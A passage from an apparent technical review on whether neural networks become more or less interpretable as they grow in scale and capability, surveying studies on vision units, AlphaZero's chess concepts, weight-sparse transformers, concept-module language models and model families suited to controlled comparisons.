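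The evidence for the rise comes from networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah says that quite a few neurons in AlexNet (2012) start to make sense to people, and that Google's InceptionV1 (2014, also called GoogLeNet) seemed noticeably clearer.

InceptionV1's features may be clearer than AlexNet's because it has more units (a unit is one filter that slides across the image), so its features have to share units less. InceptionV1 has roughly 7,000 units, while AlexNet's convolutional layers have 1,376. Total parameter counts seem to favour capability over size as the explanation, since InceptionV1 is more accurate with only 6.8 million parameters to AlexNet's 60 million or so, but most of AlexNet's parameters are in its last few layers, which are not convolutional.

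The tools may also have favoured InceptionV1. Researchers often study a unit through feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates the unit strongly. According to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, researchers tuned this method mostly on InceptionV1.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made an early attempt to measure the difference. They collected images in which people had labelled over a thousand concepts, such as lamps, legs and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and compared this region $M$ with the region $L$ that people had labelled with a concept:

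$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

The score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,000, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. The ranking of the networks stayed the same at other thresholds, though.

The last convolutional layer of ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by those of VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. This agrees with Olah's impression of AlexNet and InceptionV1. But ResNet's layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet had eight times as many chances to match a concept.

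To test the effect of width, Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's final layers and widened its last convolutional layer to 768 units. The new network was 0.5 percentage points less accurate, but it had detectors for many more concepts. So a wider layer can produce more interpretable units without any gain in capability. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

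Their result that most complicates comparisons of this kind came from replacing each unit in a layer with a random combination of all the layer's units. The next layer can undo this change exactly, so the network could still compute the same outputs, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Two equally capable networks can therefore differ fivefold in how interpretable they look, even if they compute the same function. Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but made its units much less interpretable.

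Networks with more object detectors still tended to do better when the researchers reused their features to recognise actions in photographs. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer follow-up, also concludes that interpretability is relevant to how well a network's features generalise.

### Asking people to predict what a unit responds to

A list of labelled concepts misses any concept that nobody labelled. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* avoids this by relying on people's judgement. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to decide which of two new images activated it more. The example images were either photographs or images generated by feature visualisation.

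The study covered nine models, from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 random units from each model. They recruited participants until at least 63 per model had passed their quality checks, so that 30 people judged every unit. With some harder trials included, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed every check.

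With photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), scored lower. With synthetic examples, people did worse on every model, and their scores seemed to decline as the models became more accurate.

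More training data did not raise average interpretability either, although it may have changed which layers had the most interpretable units. In the two models that had trained on 400 million images, later layers were easier to interpret than earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained only on ImageNet.

Even the score of 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were normally the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, starting with ones at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic examples, which suggests that people had learned what a unit responds to most strongly but not how it usually behaves.

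These results are strong evidence that interpretability doesn't keep rising as image networks improve. They are weaker evidence against the rise that Olah described, because the study didn't include AlexNet or anything simpler. Its oldest model is GoogLeNet, where his observations stop. GoogLeNet was already close to human accuracy on ImageNet, and his curve levels off and begins to fall around that point. A flat line with a slight decline at the end is therefore not far from what he predicted.

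The test also treats each unit as standing for one feature. A network that spread clean features across many units would score badly, as Bau and colleagues' mixed-up network did. And the test can't show how many units a network needs to recognise a dog, so it measures how easy the individual units are to interpret rather than how complex the mechanism is.

Sampling units at random may also hide a trend among the best ones. Dravid and colleagues found that in larger vision models, neurons that recur across networks are more coherent and the rest are less coherent.

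Testing every unit of GoogLeNet with people would cost about \$25,000, so the researchers released their data so that others could develop an automatic version of the test. Two of the researchers developed one with David Klindt in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). They scored more than 70 million units from 835 vision models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

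### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied how the network's concepts changed during training. The network stayed the same size throughout, so comparing it at different stages of training separates capability from scale.

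They trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from the activations in each layer. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written evaluation rules. For most concepts, the probes did badly at first and improved rapidly after about 32,000 training steps. The network also learned piece values, and after 128,000 steps the worth of a knight or a queen in pawns was close to the usual textbook values.

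As AlphaZero got stronger, probe accuracy rose and then fell for a few concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats. Stockfish's measure of material, which adds up the pieces on each side, became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. This rise and fall within a single network resembles Olah's curve.

But the fall could have happened even if AlphaZero wasn't using alien concepts. It might have represented threats in a way that a linear probe can't read, or learned a better definition of a threat than Stockfish's, one that a grandmaster might also prefer. The later layers may also have been used mainly to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns in the activations without starting from human concepts, and could not explain most of those they found in the later layers.

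### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo (chess rating) points apart, a large gap at AlphaZero's level. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction in the network's activations, with as few components as possible, along which the preferred line scored higher at every step.

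Many of these directions were useless or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that patterns from human games described at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

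Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions according to the paper, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They got no verbal explanation. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
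| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that same square. In one continuation, the weakness justified giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but this combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position, which would be less alien than having concepts with no human counterpart.

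The study has no control group, so we don't know how much the grandmasters would have improved after seeing AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. They may have learned to look for stranger moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. The researchers did run this control with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much more after training on positions that illustrated the concept than after training on random ones.

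### More accurate image networks look at different things

Image networks are another place to look for the fall, since the best ones now rival people on ImageNet. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with people. The human data came from online games in which players revealed the parts of a picture that would best help a partner recognise the object. For each network, the researchers mapped which pixels most affected its answer and correlated that map with the human one. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two groups of people.

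DenseNet121 matched people best, at 38 per cent, and more accurate networks did worse. ConvNeXt was right on 85.8 per cent of ImageNet images but matched people at only 22 per cent, the same as BagNet33, which was right on 63 per cent. Across these three networks, the match with people rises and then falls as accuracy increases. None of the scores is high, however, and half of the 84 networks did no better than a single map, used for every image, that mostly marked the centre.

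A second experiment shows only the predicted fall. People and networks classified pictures by whether they contained an animal, with only some of each picture's important parts visible. BagNet33 made the decisions most like people's, and it was one of the least accurate networks.

Comparisons with the brain show a similar reversal. Early work found that more accurate networks were better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks against recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Among these newer networks, the more accurate ones predicted the neurons' activity less well. The monkeys saw only 28 images, but the researchers found the same trend in three other datasets.

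The maps suggest why. People mostly picked out parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. The monkeys' neurons responded to faces, to other objects, and to things that usually appear near faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that best matched these neurons responded strongly to the background.

This matters for the main hypothesis because a background is only a partial cue. Water makes a boat more likely, but boats also sit on trailers. If stronger models replaced cues with the right concept, we would expect them to rely on the background less. On ImageNet, they may rely on it more. However, the maps show only which parts of an image a network uses, so they can't show whether it uses more cues in total.

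### Alien concepts or different goals?

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. The networks may have become better than people at the task and so no longer do it the way people do. Or they may rely on shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that happen to go with certain labels. Fel and colleagues consider the second explanation at least as likely. Many ImageNet labels are wrong or doubtful, so a network with a higher score isn't always better at recognizing images.

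They also showed that a network's design doesn't make the mismatch inevitable. Their "neural harmonizer" adds a penalty during training when the network's map differs from the human one. With this penalty, a ViT's match with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and its accuracy improved by about 4 percentage points. The first gain is expected, since harmonised networks are trained for this match. But they also made more human-like decisions in the animal experiment, and Linsley and colleagues found that they predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any other network, although they had been trained on neither the decisions nor the neural data.

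Much of the divergence therefore comes from what the networks learn to do. It is less clear whether a harmonised network could stay human-like at the highest accuracies. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) lists harmonised ConvNeXt networks with about 76 per cent accuracy and a match of 71 to 75 per cent. MaxViT, a network of another design, was slightly more accurate at 78.6 per cent but had a match of only 45.3 per cent. All of these accuracies are well below the 85.8 per cent that ConvNeXt reached with ordinary training. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the conclusion that better ImageNet networks are worse models of human vision, and adds that harmonised training can avoid the trade-off.

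AlphaZero is better evidence for concepts beyond human knowledge, because winning at chess doesn't depend on doubtful labels. But some of its strange moves may come from having different goals from a human player's, rather than from deeper understanding. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the grandmaster study, points out that people often simplify a winning position to save time and avoid mistakes, or complicate a drawn one hoping their opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero gets no reward for winning quickly, and it learned against an opponent as strong as itself.

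Other differences between people's preferences and a network's may come from chance. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared how the resulting networks replied to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two strongly preferred one reply and two strongly preferred another, and grandmasters consider both about equally good. If a person prefers a different move from one network, another training run might have produced a network that prefers the person's move.

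### Does the fall disappear when people have help?

In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger suggests that the curve might not fall if AI systems helped the person interpreting the model.

The grandmasters had this kind of help. An algorithm found the concepts, a weaker AlphaZero tested whether they could be taught, and the lessons came from AlphaZero's analysis. This roughly doubled the share of puzzles the grandmasters solved, which supports Hubinger's view that a concept can be unfamiliar and still understandable. But they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. One grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but missed the one in the next puzzle on the same theme, because the grandmaster worried about being a pawn down, while AlphaZero gave more weight to space.

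The players were also among the best in the world, and the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable. We can therefore infer little from the results about the candidate concepts that failed the filters, or about what an ordinary player could learn. A player can also choose AlphaZero's move without knowing how the network arrives at it. Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

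Results from automatic judges are less encouraging. In Dravid and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 judged most neurons to be less coherent in larger vision models. This hints that using an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty, though GPT-5.4 presumably learned most of its concepts from people. The automatic measure that covered 835 models can't settle the question because it was designed to predict human judgements, so it probably has the same limits.

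Hubinger's claim is about how interpretability changes as models get stronger, but the grandmasters studied AlphaZero at only one strength. Repeating the lessons with weaker and stronger versions would show how the benefit of help changes with strength. If Hubinger is right, scores without help should fall as AlphaZero improves, while scores with help stay level.

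## Does scale help when a model is trained to be simple?

Ordinary training rewards a language model only for good predictions. A mechanism with 40 parts scores the same as one with 10 if both give the same answers, so a large model could have room for simple mechanisms and never learn them. Some researchers have changed the training to penalize complexity. Their results show how size can help when a model is trained to be simple.

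### Forcing most weights to zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Nearly all of these models' weights, the parameters that connect one part of a network to another, are zero, and a zero weight is equivalent to a missing connection. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, a neuron connects to every channel, or number, in the residual stream vector. In the sparsest of the OpenAI models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels.

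After each training update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. With a target of one in 1,000, it keeps 4,000 weights in a matrix of 4 million. The model starts out dense, and the fraction of weights kept shrinks over the first half of training.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do it with every other node frozen at its average value. A node is a small unit, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Its size is the number of nonzero weights between its nodes.

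A sparse model might have small circuits only because it is a worse model, so they ran the same search on a dense model with about the same loss on Python code in general. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given target task loss.

Part of that ratio may come from how connections are counted. The search removes nodes, not single connections, so if 20 channels and 20 neurons survive in a dense model, all 400 connections between them count, including any that the task doesn't need. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to remove connections directly.

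### A circuit with nine connections

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The paper and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describe how one sparse model does this:

1. The opening token sets one channel of the residual stream if the mark is single and another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. If each neuron reads both channels, that makes four connections.
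3. Each neuron writes its result to a channel of its own, which adds two connections.
4. An attention head in layer 10 reads the first result as its key and the second as its value, which adds two more. How much the head attends to an earlier token depends on that token's key multiplied by a query from the current token. The query is practically constant here, so the head attends to wherever the detector was active.
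5. The head writes the value to the final token through the ninth connection. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

With everything else frozen, these parts still do the task almost perfectly, and the model fails without them. The main components aren't reserved for this task, though. The circuit uses nine of their 41 connections.

A second circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the earlier tokens instead of counting the brackets, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and found it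 in the full model.

Olah argued that strong models become simpler by learning the right concept, but here the constraint produced a tiny mechanism that is still a heuristic, relying on a cue. Dense models of similar capability also made errors on the same long lists. They may use the same averaging heuristic, spread over many more parts.

### What extra size buys

When the total number of parameters was fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models had a better trade-off. Widening a model without adding layers allowed smaller circuits at the same loss, or a lower loss with circuits of the same size. When the number of nonzero weights was also fixed, widening the model made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss.

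A wider model can spread the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer of them. But those connections can be arranged in more ways, so the whole model takes more bits to describe. If a million weights are nonzero, recording which ones takes about 4.7 million bits in a model with 10 million weights and about 8.1 million bits in a model with 100 million. Total complexity can therefore rise while per-task complexity falls.

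Limits on how many neurons are active at once give a similar picture. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) varied this number, $K$, and the relative width of the MLPs, $M$, in small models, and fitted the loss as

$$L = c \, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}.$$

Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, which making the MLP about 2.3 times as wide offsets. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) penalised active neurons in a set of larger models, in which the bigger models also had more training text. The average number of active neurons fell from 39 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion. Without the penalty, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had 911 active neurons.

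In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training models of the same size on more data made them better at predicting code but, unlike making them wider, generally made their circuits larger. This is some evidence against the idea that capability itself makes mechanisms simpler, though it comes from a brief remark in an appendix about small models. It fits better with the view that mechanisms become simpler when a model has more room for them.

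The result also depends on what counts as simple. In one test, the researchers replaced each node's activation with one of two values, since a node that is either on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, circuits from larger models tended to hold up better after this change, though the results were noisy. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but made their activations harder to reduce to two values.

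Nobody knows whether these results hold at the size of current models. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and even GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same capability, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. In a forum post with the same title as the paper (2025), Leo Gao called it unlikely that anyone would train frontier models this way, and hoped instead for a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

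### Does the full model use the small circuit?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model.

Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. It used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. So a search that can switch off any nodes can create a new mechanism as well as find an existing one.

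The search can also find the wrong mechanism for a real task. In one task, the model reads two names and has to choose the pronoun that fits the first. If the names in the examples always differ in gender, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough on such examples. Many of them almost always failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer a probability of 81 per cent in those cases, so it must have been using a different mechanism.

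Drori mostly set the removed nodes to zero, and suspects that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given larger but more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the search rather than against sparse training, but they weaken the evidence on scale. A wider model has more nodes to combine, so the search might find a smaller circuit in it even if the model's own mechanism were no simpler.

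Some evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on this search. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'", and the researchers tested the rule on new text. Rules passed this test for 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in Drori's sparse model and 1.5 per cent in a dense model of the same design. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, the figure was 15 per cent. These rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The study didn't compare sparse models of different sizes.

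### Building labelled concepts into the model

Guide Labs takes another approach, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They add a concept module between a transformer's last layer and the step that turns the final vector into predictions. The module rebuilds that vector as a sum of three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

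The first part, $\hat{k}$, combines directions for labelled concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine. There are more than 33,000 of these concepts, and an automatic system marked where they occur in the training text. The second part, $\hat{u}$, combines directions for about three times as many concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what these two parts don't capture. The last step of the model is linear, so we can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of "Paris".

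The researchers trained two kinds of model over a thousandfold range of computing power. One kind predicts the next token, and the other fills in blanked-out tokens. All four measures they tracked improved with computing power in both kinds. The last column of the table gives the results for Steerling-8B, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | What it tests | Improves mainly with | Steerling-8B |
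|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether the module detects the labelled concepts in a passage | Parameters | 0.002 (best is 0) |
| Independence loss | Whether labelled and discovered concepts carry separate information | Parameters | 1.55 (best is 0) |
| Concept contribution | How much of a prediction comes from concepts rather than the residual | Both | 0.876 (best is 1) |
| Concept alignment | Whether the tokens a concept promotes fit its label, as rated by a language model | Data | 3.77 (best is 5) |

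To separate the effects of size and data, they fitted each measure $m$ to the number of parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$:

$$m = e \pm \left(\frac{a}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}\right),$$

where $e$ is the value that the measure approaches with unlimited scale, and $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants chosen to fit the results. This explained 62 to 94 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 49 to 75 per cent for computing power alone. For concept alignment in the next-token models, the parameter term was negligible and $\beta$ was 0.154, so each doubling of the data closed about 10 per cent of the remaining gap. Guide Labs suggests that a larger model has more room to encode concepts, while more text clarifies what they mean.

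The fits predicted Steerling-8B well on three of four measures. On the fourth, independence loss, the model's 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted from computing power alone, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by the fit with separate terms for parameters and data. Guide Labs reports the result as better than expected, based on the first prediction. The loss also rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, which the researchers attribute partly to an overly difficult training schedule.

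These results come from a company measuring its own architecture, and the measures can't be applied to an ordinary model because it has no concept module. The training also directly rewards the module for detecting labelled concepts, keeping the two kinds of concept separate and leaving little in the residual, so it is unsurprising that larger models do these things better. Concept alignment is the exception because the training doesn't directly reward it, and it is also the measure that depends most on data.

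The smallest models are at a disadvantage because the library of concepts is the same size for every model. The module takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with 10 million, but about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. Some of the improvement with size may come from reducing this disadvantage, which ordinary small models don't have.

A bigger problem for the question of mechanisms is that the module only divides up the final vector, which ordinary transformer layers produce. A model could use dozens of tangled components to identify that a passage is about France and still score perfectly on all four measures. Guide Labs itself calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model" in its summary of the work (2026). The company has shown that its models' last step becomes easier to read with scale, with a much smaller loss of efficiency than weight sparsity causes. Steerling-8B scores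 within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

### Affording a simple mechanism and having one

A wide model can always reproduce a narrower one if its extra weights are set to zero. So if we measure complexity by counting nonzero connections, the simplest mechanism that reaches a given level of performance can't become more complex as models get wider. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that it becomes simpler.

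Whether ordinary models have simpler mechanisms at larger scale depends on how training uses the extra capacity. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, can even make mechanisms less simple. In the linear model with 100 identical features, it favours spreading the weight over all 100, while a penalty on the number of nonzero weights would favour using only one.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a fairly large model could be simpler. The researchers further trained two finished models, GPT-2 Small and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, to use as few attention connections between tokens as possible while keeping the loss below a set limit. OLMo ended up using 0.44 per cent of the possible connections, while its loss rose only from 2.25 to 2.29. Across the two models, circuits for particular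 tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. OLMo could evidently do almost the same work with much simpler attention, which its original training had not produced. However, the MLPs may have taken over some of the work, and two models from different families aren't enough to establish a trend with size.

A dense model might still contain the simple mechanism in a form that is hard to see. To look for it, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. So the dense model represents the type of mark in a way that the bridge can find, but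 this doesn't show that its circuit has only about nine connections. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

The Pythia models, which were not trained to be simple, offer a rough comparison. Gao and colleagues' sparse models had smaller circuits when they were made wider without adding layers. But Makou and colleagues found copying circuits of almost the same size, at equal thresholds, in the two Pythia models that differ mainly in width. They counted edges between whole attention heads and MLPs, so the count would not reflect any simplification inside those components.

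## How could models of different scale be compared to settle it?

The two Pythia models that differ mainly in width happen to be close to a controlled comparison. Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models that differ in several ways at once. With public models, researchers can now vary most of these factors one at a time, at least at small scale.

### What else changes with size

Larger models are often trained on more text. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 2 trillion tokens and the 27-billion-parameter version on 14 trillion, so a difference between them could come from either size or the amount of training text. The ten Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, avoid this problem because they were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. But the smallest got about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25, so they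 still differ in how thoroughly they were trained.

Better data can also make a model more capable without making it larger. Architecture matters because larger models usually have more layers and heads, and circuit size seems to increase with both. The same task may also be trivial for a large model but barely possible for a small one.

The last confound is that a feature dictionary may fit a small model better than a large one, even if both models get dictionaries of the same size. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fits a separate scaling law for sparse autoencoders in each layer of two Gemma 2 models, and relates the differences between layers to the geometry of their activations. If layers of one model need different dictionaries, two models probably do too.

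It would be better to match dictionaries by how much of the model's performance they preserve. A small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in performance, so Bushnaq and colleagues convert the loss into training compute. In one of their tests, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, the level the original model had reached after 27 per cent of its training. By the same measure, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features reduces the model to the level it would reach with 10 per cent of its training compute. Researchers could pick a dictionary for each model that recovers the same share of its training compute, such as 25 per cent.

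### Four comparisons that separate scale from capability

The simplest comparison follows one model through training, so its size stays fixed while its loss falls. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training). *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs, each with a new random seed, for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. For larger models, the Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

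Researchers should average their measurements over several neighbouring checkpoints, because Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads exchange roles even late in training and that circuit sizes can fluctuate a lot with no clear pattern. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, a head that copied names stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens of training, although the model could still do the task.

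More capable checkpoints have also seen more text. The small Pythia models can partly separate the two, because accuracy on standard tests dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all the repeated sizes below 410 million parameters. If mechanisms get simpler because a model gets better, they should become more complex again during this drop, even though the model is still training.

To hold capability fixed instead, we can compare a finished small model with a larger one partway through training, at the point where both have the same loss. A formula that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla experiments gives a rough idea of where to look:

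$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For a model with 160 million parameters and 300 billion tokens, the last two terms are 0.66 and 0.25. With 410 million parameters, the middle term is 0.48, so the last one has to be 0.43 to give the same loss. That happens after about 43 billion tokens, or around step 20,000 in Pythia. Researchers would then measure the loss of the checkpoints near that step and take the closest match.

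In this pair, the larger model was trained on only a seventh as much text. This helps separate the effect of text from that of capability. As a single model trains, it becomes more capable as it processes more text, but when two models are matched on loss, the smaller one has processed more. An effect of text alone would therefore show up differently in the two comparisons. A drawback is that the larger model also has twice as many layers. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters have the same number of layers and heads, and by the formula the larger should match the smaller's loss after about 50 billion tokens, but there is only one training run of the larger model on this data.

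A third approach keeps size fixed and varies the data. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion parameters) and three seeds. Models of the same size get the same number of tokens, so a better one is better because of its data. Among the largest models, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was as high as 2 percentage points, so a comparison should use two datasets whose models differ in accuracy by clearly more than that. Some of the datasets leave out code or mathematics, so the tasks should not depend on either.

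OpenEuroLLM (2025) describes a smaller set of models, open-sci-ref, that also varies the amount of training text. It covers 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, eight datasets, and training runs of 50 billion, 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's predictions, could also produce a more capable model of the same size. A fair test would compare the distilled model with an otherwise identical one trained on the same text without distillation. Google used distillation for Gemma 3 but did not release undistilled versions for comparison, so someone would have to train them.

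The last comparison is between wide and deep models of similar size. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models on the same data, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, vectors of 256 to 3,072 dimensions, and 3 to 80 layers. Each of the larger sizes has one model of standard shape, one wide model and one deep model. They saved checkpoints every 2 billion tokens. These checkpoints are easier to compare than Pythia's because the learning rate stays constant after a short warm-up, whereas Pythia's falls during training.

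Models of different shape also need matching by loss, because shape affects loss even at equal size. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), a model with 20 million parameters had a loss of 1.29 with one layer, 1.09 with four, and about 1.06 with 16 or more. At equal size, the wider of these models have more room in the residual stream but fewer neurons. The one-layer model has a stream of 1,276 dimensions and 4,898 neurons, while the 48-layer model has 192 dimensions and 33,168 neurons.

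### Which models to use

None of these sets has ready-made feature dictionaries at every size. Gemma 3 and Qwen have them for a range of sizes, but neither allows a clean comparison of scale. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer of every Gemma 3 model has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 features, each at two levels of sparsity. They cover both the pretrained models and the versions trained to follow instructions.

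In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, which covers seven models. The Daily Pac's *Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists five dense models, which use all their parameters for every token: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 2, 9 and 27 billion. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which are harder to compare by size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. The 8- and 9-billion-parameter models come from different generations. If the newer one is more capable, comparing them would show the effect of capability at roughly equal size, although the generations probably also differ in data and design.

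| Models | Parameters | Best use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, PolyPythias | 14M to 12B | Checkpoints, equal loss | Repeated runs only up to 410M |
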